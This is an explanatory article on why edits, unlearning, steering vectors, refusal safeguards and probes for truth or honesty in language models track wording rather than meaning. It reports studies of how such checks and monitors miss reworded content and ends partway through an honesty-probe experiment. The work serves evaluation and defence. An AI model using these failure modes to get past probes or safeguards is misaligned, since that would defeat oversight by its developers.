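# Making interventions on language models act on meaning rather than wording

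## What it means for an intervention to depend on wording

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After training one, developers often need to change it because a fact has gone out of date, or because the model explains how to do something dangerous or complies too readily with harmful requests. Retraining costs too much for most of these changes, so developers use narrower tools that rewrite one fact, train away a body of knowledge, shift the model's internal activity while it runs, or teach it to refuse. They build these tools from examples with particular wording, so a developer who wants to change how a model treats some content can easily change only how it treats certain phrases.

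### From text to representations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, in a table. "Bank" starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a sum that grows from layer to layer:

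vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

A token's representation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. Researchers usually represent a whole text by the last token's vector or the average of all its tokens' vectors.

The sum starts from the lookup table, so the initial representation depends only on the word. Later layers add information from context, which gives the two senses of "bank" different representations. The choice of layer for an intervention therefore matters a good deal. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrases had dissimilar vectors in the early layers and similar ones in the central layers.

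### Directions, probes and steering vectors

A direction is a line in this space of vectors along which a property appears to vary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects the idea to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step can serve as a direction for gender. Projecting a text's representation onto a direction, which takes a single dot product, measures how strongly the text shows the property.

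Not every property is represented as a single direction. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, for example. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction only makes sense for a stated model, layer, property and dataset. Their example is a small model that plays the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to identify stones as black or white from its activations reached 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers trained to identify them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. The activations contained the information, but in terms of whose stone it was rather than its colour.

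Those classifiers are probes. To build one, a developer collects texts with and without some property, records the model's representations of them at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes are the standard way to read a model's activations, and developers use them to both study and monitor models. A successful probe shows that information about the property is present in the representations, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Lee and colleagues treat that as a separate claim that needs its own test.

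*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a way to build and use a steering vector. A developer averages the model's activations on examples that show a property, subtracts the average for examples that do not, and adds the difference to the activations while the model runs. Because each layer adds to a running sum, the added vector carries forward into every later layer.

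If every harmful example contains the word "bomb" and no harmless one does, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages reflects the word as well as the harm, and the data can't be used to separate the two. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also pick up other factors that happen to occur with the target.

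### The interventions

Fact editing changes a model's weights, or attaches a small extra component, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. After a good edit, the model gives the new answer however the question is worded, and its answers about neighbouring facts stay the same.

Knowledge removal, also called unlearning, trains a model to lose a body of knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen. The developer specifies that knowledge with a forget set, a collection of examples the model should no longer be able to answer or complete.

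Steering adds a vector to a model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to shift sentiment, reduce toxic output, and make models more or less likely to refuse.

Developers stop a model from helping with harmful requests by training it to refuse or by adding a separate classifier that blocks the exchange. These safeguards should respond to how harmful a request is, regardless of how alarming its words are.

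### Miss and spillover

Suppose one developer edits a fact about an invented person, "Mira Tolland works for Halden Optics," into a model that used to name a different employer, and another developer removes the same fact from a model that already has it. Six invented prompts show what each developer should want.

| Kind of prompt | Prompt | After an edit that adds the fact | After removal of the fact |
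|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | "Mira Tolland works for" | Halden Optics | No longer Halden Optics |
| Paraphrase | "The company that employs Mira Tolland is" | Halden Optics | No longer Halden Optics |
| Translation | "Mira Tolland travaille pour" | Halden Optics | No longer Halden Optics |
| Indirect question | "Which company's badge does Mira Tolland wear to the office?" | Halden Optics | No longer Halden Optics |
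| Lexical distractor | "Joren Tolland works for" | Same answer as before | Same answer as before |
| Unrelated prompt | "At sea level, water boils at" | Same answer as before | Same answer as before |

A safeguard or steering vector meant to keep Mira Tolland's employer private should make the model withhold the employer whenever a prompt requests it, and should not change the model's answers to questions about Joren Tolland or boiling water. A probe for the same content should separate the prompts that request Mira's employer from those that don't.

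A miss occurs when the intervention fails on the target content because someone has worded it differently. For example, the edited model might complete the French prompt with the old employer. Spillover occurs when the intervention affects other content, often because that content shares words with the target. The edited model might now place Joren at Halden Optics too. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that edits disturbed prompts about other facts more when those prompts reused the words of the edit.

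Researchers who work on editing measure reliability, generality and locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the example of updating the answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" to Claudia Sheinbaum. Reliability is success on that question, generality is success on rephrased versions of it, and locality is the absence of change on unrelated questions. Misses lower generality, and spillover lowers locality. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares generality and locality to recall and precision in classification, and likewise combines them as a harmonic mean.

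According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), researchers broadly agree that edits generalize very badly beyond the examples used to make them. The paper argues formally that this is because the edit data alone do not determine what the model should do on other, more complex prompts. For example, many different models would complete "Mira Tolland works for" correctly but give different answers about the badge.

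Either error is easy to avoid if one ignores the other. An intervention that does nothing never affects unrelated prompts, and a model that answers "Halden Optics" to every prompt never fails on a rewording. A stronger intervention tends to affect both more rewordings and more unrelated prompts. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured this in *KLOD* while editing 3,000 facts into Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their method stops strengthening an edit once the new answer reaches a chosen probability. With that threshold at 0.85, the model scored 47.37 out of 100 on paraphrases and 44.75 on leaving unrelated prompts unchanged. With the threshold at its maximum, the paraphrase score rose to 62.35 and the other fell to 19.48. The harmonic mean of the two scores fell from about 46 to about 30, so the stronger edit was worse overall if both errors count equally. The weaker edit scored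 99.70 on the training wording, so a developer who tested only that wording would have seen neither error.

This trade-off arises when adjusting the setting of a single method, and a better method can reduce both errors. Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with two other fine-tuning methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. On paraphrases, KLOD scored 68.10, while the others scored 55.20 and 51.13. On unrelated prompts, it scored 29.45, while the others scored 8.13 and 7.68. Even KLOD's edits, however, changed most of what they should have left alone.

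### What counts as semantic

People use the word "semantic" loosely, but it can be given a testable definition. A representation or an intervention is semantic, with respect to some content, if it stays stable when a rewording keeps that content and responds when a small change of words alters it. Both conditions are necessary. A filter that blocks everything is stable under rewording but doesn't respond when the content changes. A filter that matches one exact sentence responds to every small change, including those that keep the content.

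*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs with many words in common, gives a test case. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but something quite different from "Flights from Florida to New York", which has exactly the same words as the first phrase.

The definition is weakest at the phrase "keeps that content". In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure, then gives examples where sameness depends on the situation. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" usually report the same thing, but the difference may matter to someone who loves dogs and dislikes chihuahuas. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the club wasn't a sports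 club. Wahle concludes that future systems should treat meaning as a matter of degree and show uncertainty where people disagree.

People disagree somewhat about what counts as a paraphrase. For the PAWS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues asked five raters whether each pair was a paraphrase, and individual raters matched the majority on 92% to 95% of the judgments. The researchers then kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that PAWS scores only reflect performance on the clear cases.

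The Tolland example has similar borderline cases. Suppose an agency employs her as a contractor and sends her to Halden Optics every day. She wears a Halden badge, and one could fairly say that she works for Halden, but "the company that employs Mira Tolland" is now the agency. If an edit makes the model answer "Halden Optics" to all of these prompts, it is unclear whether the edit is following the meaning or overreaching. Whoever builds or judges the intervention has to settle such cases before the test, because afterward it is tempting to settle them in whatever way makes the intervention look successful.

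What counts as mere wording also depends on what the intervention targets. "Can you pass the salt?" and "Please pass me the salt" make the same request, so a safeguard that tracks requests should treat them alike, but a steering vector for politeness or directness may reasonably distinguish them.

### Early evidence of word-overlap shortcuts

The worry about wording is older than most of these interventions and comes from work on classifiers that compare two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that classifiers took the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", so they generated thousands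 of such pairs from templates. All four classifiers they tested had done well on the standard test. On pairs where such a shortcut fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%.

The training data encouraged the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that broke it. Results on PAWS also suggest that the training data was responsible. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored over 90% on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora after training on such pairs, but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85%. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but the usual data contained few examples that required it.

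Larger models and longer training also reduced reliance on word overlap. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured this reliance as accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one. They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the word-overlap pairs from McCoy and colleagues. After one pass through the training data, the gap was 89.7 points for the smaller version and 18.4 for the larger. After six passes, it was 21.2 and 4.2. Accuracy on the standard test differed by less than four points across all of these models, so almost none of the change would have been visible from that test alone.

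A model can narrow the gap without becoming much more accurate, though. The smaller BERT cut its gap from 93.7 to 18.5 points, partly because its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on pairs where the shortcut works. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of pair rose from about 50% to about 53%, barely better than guessing. On PAWS, the best model that Bandel and colleagues trained reached only 56.6%.

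Recent models still rely on shared words to some extent. Rizwan and colleagues found errors of this kind throughout the layers of recent models, including some trained specifically to compare meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, in the nine models it studied, two uses of the same word still had more similar activations than two words with the same meaning.

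## Measuring whether a representation follows wording or meaning

Before building a probe or a steering vector, a developer has to choose a layer and a way of turning a text into one vector. Both choices affect how much the result depends on wording. One way to measure this dependence is to compare distances between vectors. If a representation follows meaning, a sentence should lie closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that reuses its words to say something else. Rizwan and colleagues built a test on this idea and ran it at every layer of several models.

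### The triplet test

Each test item has an anchor, a paraphrase and a lexical distractor. In one triplet, the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor is "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building". The distractor changes one word of the anchor, while the paraphrase changes the verb and the word order. The test has five steps.

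1. Run the model on each text separately and record every token's vector at one layer.
2. Turn those vectors into a single vector for the text, either by averaging them (mean pooling) or by keeping only the last one, which in most language models is the only one that can reflect the whole text.
3. Divide the vector by its own length. Every text then has a vector of length 1, and only the directions differ.
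4. Measure the straight-line distance between each pair of texts. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity rank the pairs in the same order.
5. Count a success if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

The success rate at a layer is the share of triplets that succeed. With d for the distance at that layer:

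success rate = (number of triplets where d(anchor, paraphrase) < min[d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)]) ÷ (number of triplets)

Suppose the motorcycle triplet has these invented distances at some layer: 0.62 between anchor and paraphrase, 0.21 between anchor and distractor, and 0.66 between paraphrase and distractor. The triplet fails because the anchor is farther from the paraphrase than from the distractor. A filter at this layer that blocked everything within 0.3 of the anchor would block the distractor (a spillover) and let the paraphrase through (a miss).

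If the three distances fell in random order, a third of triplets would succeed. A success rate well below a third means shared words bias the comparison toward the wrong answer.

### Results by layer and type of training

Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, open models from Meta and Google. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

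The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact contains prompts about facts. For example, the prompt "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The researchers kept the five distractors that shared the most wording with each prompt, which gave 125,000 triplets from 5,000 facts. SugarCrepe++ contains 4,752 sets of image captions. Its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes within the caption.

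Overlap errors became less common in the later layers but did not disappear. Instruction tuning made little difference up to about the middle of the network. After that, success rates rose faster in the tuned models than in the pretrained ones, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even near the final layer. A developer who has tested a pretrained model should therefore repeat the test on the tuned version, at least for the later layers.

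The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. This is limited evidence that they follow meaning, because a model can pass by matching a name that the anchor and paraphrase share and the distractor lacks. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and struggled when it changed only a colour, a size, or a relation such as who does what to whom.

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar weakness in more than 25 embedding models, using triplets about formal relations between concepts, such as whether one class is a subclass of another. The best model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was correct on 73.9% of all triplets but only 57.2% of those where the wrong text had very high word overlap with the anchor. OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-large fell from 38.8% to 15.5%. Training a model for similarity evidently doesn't guarantee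 that it will separate texts that differ in one important word.

The same weakness affects automatic scores for comparing texts. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 news articles and had a language model write a distractor for each, a text that reused the article's words but said something unrelated. BERTScore, a metric that compares token representations, scored the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%. A developer who filters candidate paraphrases with such a score may keep distractors.

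### Separating word overlap from meaning

A representation can fail a triplet even if it contains information about meaning. The paraphrase usually differs from the anchor in many words, while the distractor differs in only one or two, so the difference in wording can outweigh the difference in meaning.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured how much this matters for similarity thresholds in agent systems, which accept a text if its embedding is close enough to a reference. In test examples written the natural way, statements that reverse the reference share most of its words, while full restatements share few. The average overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair) was about 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When the overlap was equal, this difference disappeared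 or went the other way, and the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings did respond to meaning, but the difference in word overlap hid this in the usual examples.

The remedy is to vary meaning and overlap independently. For the motorcycle anchor, that requires four kinds of text, of which only the distractor comes from SugarCrepe++:

| Compared with "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" | Many shared words | Few shared words |
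|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Inside of a building, a motorcycle is parked" | "Someone has left a motorbike indoors" |
| Different meaning | "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building" | "There's a motorbike standing in the open air" |

The two texts in each column have about equal overlap, so comparing them shows whether the representation responds to meaning. Comparing the lower left text with the upper right one puts wording and meaning in conflict, as in the triplet test.

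*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses the same design for single words and reduces the result to one number. It measures how much the active neurons overlap between two uses of a word or of two words, then computes:

lexical contribution ratio = (overlap for same word, different sense − overlap for different word, same sense) ÷ (overlap for same word, same sense − overlap for different word, different sense)

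For example, if the overlaps were 0.40 and 0.20 in the numerator and 0.50 and 0.10 in the denominator, the ratio would be (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.5. Sharing the word would add 0.30 to the baseline of 0.10, while sharing the sense would add only 0.10. A ratio above zero means word form contributes more than meaning, and a ratio of 1 means word form accounts for all the overlap. The calculation assumes that the two contributions are additive, which the paper checked for its own data.

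The relevant comparison depends on the intervention. A filter that uses raw distance will make the errors that the triplet test reveals. A trained probe can learn to use some directions and ignore others, so it may succeed at a layer that fails the triplet test, provided the matched comparison shows that the layer responds to meaning.

### Grammatical construction

Wording includes grammar as well as vocabulary. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* compared sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Its similarity score is 1 when matched sentences have the same nearest neighbours in their respective sets, and 0 when the neighbours are unrelated. In DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, the score stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined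 the last six tokens' vectors end to end. When they averaged the vectors instead, which discards word order, the score was lower but still above 0.4. The representations therefore still reflect grammatical form, even at layers where paraphrases also have similar representations.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested whether grammar alone changes a model's answers. They took 239 policy statements, such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry", and rewrote them in six ways. Two reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or by replacing a word with its opposite. The other four kept it: a passive version, a sentence that begins "It is the vaccination certificate that", a sentence that begins "What the organizers of events should be able to request is", and a version with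 "make a request for" in place of "request". Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, with 30 sampled answers per prompt.

The researchers then separated the variation in answers due to the policy, the phrasing and random sampling. For Gemma-3-4B, changing the policy typically moved the answer by 2.10 to 2.31 points. A rewrite that kept the meaning moved it by 0.63 to 1.23 points, well above the 0.24 to 0.42 points due to sampling. The "make a request" version had the least effect, and the "It is" version had the most. These rewrites moved Gemma-3-12B's answers less, by 0.53 to 0.92 points.

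Reversals caused the most contradictions, in which a model leaned the same way on a statement and its opposite. Depending on the rewrite, Gemma-3-4B gave answers inconsistent with the statements' meanings on 3.5% to 27.0% of pairs, and Qwen3-14B did so on 0% to 14.3%. This count includes only pairs where the model leaned clearly on both statements. The larger models more often gave answers near neutral, so their rates were lower partly because they expressed fewer clear opinions.

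Some of the movement may be legitimate. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests a contrast with other documents, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of meaning may remain despite their manual checks. But emphasis alone does not easily explain an average shift of about a point on a seven-point scale.

To find where in the model the shift occurs, they used activation patching. They saved an activation from the last position of the original prompt, inserted it at the last position of the rewritten prompt, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original. Replacing the full output of a middle-to-late layer restored the original answer best, and replacing only the attention or MLP output worked much less well. This is partly because a layer's full output includes everything that earlier layers have added, so replacing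 it just before the answer replaces the answer itself. The experiment shows at which layers the wording effect has reached the last position, but the effect may have begun in earlier layers or at other tokens.

### Token-identity probes and benchmark scores

When the success rate is low at a layer, it helps to know whether the exact words are easy to read there and whether the layer is useful for tasks that require meaning, both of which Rizwan and colleagues measured.

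To measure how easily the words can be read from each layer, they trained a token-identity probe for each one. The probe is a linear map trained to turn a token's vector at that layer back into the token's starting vector in the lookup table. It predicts the token whose starting vector best matches the result. The map initially leaves vectors unchanged, and training mildly penalises departures from this starting point to discourage the probe from learning an elaborate translation of its own.

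The probes identified tokens very accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that word identity was easy to read in early layers and harder in later ones, while inflection, such as tense or number, remained readable throughout. A vector can also contain information about neighbouring words, which a probe for its own token would miss. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained probes on two Llama models to predict nearby tokens as well as the vector's own.

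Rizwan and colleagues measured how well each layer captures meaning by scoring its text vectors on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection that includes classifying texts by topic, retrieving relevant documents and rating the similarity of two sentences. On classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose from the early layers, stalled or fell at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth, then recovered. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally improved but were noisy. In a separate test on Gemma 3, a probe for identifying word senses showed the same weakness in the middle layers.

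In this region, then, the probes identify the exact tokens least accurately, benchmark scores are often weak, and overlap errors are most common. The overlap errors may occur because the model transforms the same words in similar ways, so two texts that share words can keep similar vectors even after those vectors have moved far from the lookup table. Whatever the cause, poor token-identity accuracy isn't evidence that a layer represents meaning.

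### Which layers carry meaning best

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) viewed the middle layers more favourably in *Layer by Layer*. They tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They linked this to compression in models that predict the next token, where the vectors within a text spread over fewer directions in the middle layers. They suggested that this removes noise while keeping what matters.

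*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 32 tasks on larger models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, where it was 10–20% better than in early or late layers. Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, usually found the highest scores in the last few layers and weak scores exactly where compression was strongest. Both sides agree that the final layer is often not the best choice.

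Other work favors layers somewhat past the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study of multilingual models that found the correlation between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined. The review takes this to mean that the first and last layers handle a particular language while intermediate layers are more conceptual.

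Differences between tasks explain some of the disagreement. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that studies disagree because predicting the next word benefits from the full depth of a model, while classification and retrieval work best from its middle. That can't explain the disagreement here, since Rizwan and colleagues also used MTEB. Differences among the MTEB tasks are more relevant. The 32 tasks cover classification, clustering and reranking, and Rizwan and colleagues found no weak region for clustering or reranking. The results for classification still conflict, however.

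The choice of comparison sentences also matters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* found paraphrases most similar in central layers, but it compared them with other sentences in the dataset rather than with distractors written to share their words. A layer can group sentences by topic and still fail to distinguish a sentence about a motorcycle inside a building from one about a motorcycle outside. The triplet result is therefore more relevant to an intervention that must respond to such differences.

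In the same study, paraphrase similarity also varied by model. It peaked much earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7B, then fell to a minimum that the other two lacked. At its best layer, Gemma ranked the correct paraphrase among the top three candidates for 55% of sentences, compared with 85% for DeepSeek and 91% for Qwen. The weak region in the triplet study may therefore be partly due to the Gemma 3 family, which supplied one of that study's main models, although Llama 3.2 showed it too.

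Pooling changes the size of the effect more than it changes the overall pattern. On CounterFact, mean pooling gave pretrained and instruction-tuned models consistently higher success rates than the last token did, but the two methods were often comparable on SugarCrepe++. Mean-pooling results dipped in the middle layers, where last-token results improved little, and both were better in later layers. Last-token results also depended more on the instruction placed before the text. According to *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token vectors degrade sharply as texts get longer, because early words only weakly influence the last position.

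Mean pooling isn't always the right choice. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) switched embedding models to last-token pooling after training them with a different kind, and their average scores fell by 23 to 26 points. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that reading sentiment from a direction worked almost equally well with the last token or the average, but worse in every case with the highest-scoring token.

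Compression is a poor guide to the best layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced it to the start-of-text token, whose vector can grow a thousand times larger than the others. When they removed the MLP output behind this growth in Llama 3 8B, most of the compression disappeared. A low spread of directions may therefore reflect one enormous vector more than any summary of the text's meaning. Including that vector in mean pooling could also distort the average, because it adds nearly the same large vector to every text, with a weight that depends on the text's length.

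The best layer to use probably depends on both the task and the model, so it isn't safe to assume a fixed depth. Middle layers can work well for broad topic tasks, but distinctions between texts with nearly the same words tend to become reliable in later layers, if at all.

### What to measure on a new model

Most of this evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier, so a developer should run the triplet test on the model that the intervention will change. The examples should come from the target content and include same and different meanings, each with high and low word overlap. For the fact that Mira Tolland works for Halden Optics, a distractor about Joren Tolland is easy to distinguish because the name is different. "Mira Tolland sued Halden Optics" and "Halden Optics works for Mira Tolland" are harder and more informative. Rewordings should include passives and other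 changes in sentence structure, and translations if the intervention has to work in other languages.

The developer should compute success rates at every layer, using the same pooling as the intervention, and report them separately for changes of name, attribute and relation. An overall success rate can hide a complete failure on relations. If the pooling is an average, the developer may also want to compute it with and without the first token. For a wider search, *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling methods, including averages over content words only.

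With 200 independent triplets, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The developer should choose the layer on one set of triplets and report its success rate on another, because the best of 40 layers will have an inflated success rate on the triplets used to choose it. Scoring each layer on a task close to the intended use then helps to distinguish a layer that follows wording from one that represents the content poorly in general. A token-identity probe is useful for diagnosing a failure, but the developer shouldn't use it to choose the layer.

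## Training probes that survive rewording

After choosing a layer, a developer usually trains a probe there. Researchers have closely studied probes for truth and lying, and found that many had learned something else. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem back to the truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023. Those probes separated true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes failed on simple negations. The probes had probably learned features that accompanied truth in the training data.

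A probe can also fail on reworded text because the model itself represents the property less clearly when the wording is unusual, in which case no probe at that layer can do well. Better training data helps a probe that has learned a wording cue, but it can't recover information that the activations don't contain.

### Telling the two failures apart

Most studies of probes report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one:

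AUC = (true–false pairs where the true statement scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ (all true–false pairs)

Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

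To find out why a probe fails on reworded text, a developer can compare two probes. A frozen probe is trained on the original text and tested on reworded text. A retrained probe is trained on reworded text and tested on other text reworded in the same way.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The original probe follows the property across these rewordings |
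| Low | High | The original probe learned a cue, but the property is still readable |
| Low | Low | The model represents the property less clearly, or the rewording damaged the text |
| High | Low | The retrained probe learned a cue of its own or had too little data |

### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the retrained version of this test with more than 2,000 probes. They used ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four datasets, True-False, contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three are MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The researchers paired each question in these three with a right or wrong answer.

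They measured truth in three ways. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, use the last token's activations. The third, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

The researchers then altered the texts with one to five typos, stray punctuation as often as every five characters, negation, the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or machine translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity:

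perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and more surprising text has higher perplexity. As a check, the researchers compared perplexity with word-sequence counts in OLMo's public training data. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences (correlation of −0.69).

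On Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and AUC fell as perplexity rose. The neural-network probe also lost accuracy on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU. Haller and colleagues measured each decline as a standardised slope, with more negative values meaning a faster fall. On MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in the standard test, AUC started higher but fell at least as fast (−0.67, against −0.53 for the full set). Developers therefore can't assume that a probe will still detect truth just because the model can answer the question correctly.

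The decline varied widely between models. On True-False, the neural-network probe's slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. A slope can also be flat because the probe started near chance and had little room to decline. Haller and colleagues excluded the 1B Llama model from their comparison of sizes because its AUC was 0.59 even on the original statements. For the linear probe on Gemma 3 4B, the slopes and their standard errors round to zero on all four datasets, so that probe may never have worked.

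### How far the retraining test can be trusted

The study shows that retraining often fails to restore a truth probe. Its evidence that the model's own representation has broken down is weaker, partly because of how the researchers chose layers. They picked the best layer on the original text and reused it for the altered text. For most models they tried only six layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, none of the six lay between the 28th and the eighth from the end, so the search left out much of the region where other studies found meaning easiest to read. P(True), which doesn't depend on a choice of layer, declined much less on this model, with a slope of −0.37 on True-False. Evidently the model could still use some of the information that the probes missed.

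Noise can also remove information from the text. A typo in a name or number may leave a statement that nobody could judge with confidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) demonstrates this problem with small models trained to combine the results of several noisy studies. On noisier data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score that any method could obtain also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still reached about the same share of the best possible score, so its lower score doesn't show that the representation was damaged. For text with typos, a developer could estimate the best possible score by asking people to judge the altered statements.

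Negation needs separate treatment because it reverses the truth of a statement, so the label must be reversed too. Haller and colleagues found that negation had no effect on their retrained probes, and concluded that the earlier failures on negation came from the probes, not the representation. That is plausible, but a probe trained only on negated statements could succeed without any representation of what "not" does. It could detect whether "Paris" and "France" belong together and output the opposite label.

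A harder test is to train probes on some sentence forms and topics and test them on others. Garg reviewed Marks and Tegmark's 2023 results for two Llama 2 models. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were 75% accurate on the negated versions with the 13B model and 37% with the 70B model. Probes trained on both plain and negated city statements were 96% accurate with the 13B model and 99% with the 70B model on negated statements about Spanish translations. Training on both forms apparently let the probes find a direction for truth that didn't depend on whether a statement contained "not".

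Haller and colleagues found that translation sharply reduced AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't explain every failure. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages because the same content splits into different numbers of tokens.

The researchers left ordinary paraphrases out of their alterations because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning and are unfamiliar enough. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reported an AUC of 0.926 on "paraphrased" answers to questions that the probe had not seen in training. But those paraphrases only added openings such as "To be precise" to the original answer, so the result is little evidence of how the probe handles changes to the answer itself.

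### An honesty direction that failed on paraphrases

A test with real paraphrases gave a much worse result. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The versions differed only in their adapters, small sets of extra weights added during fine-tuning. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

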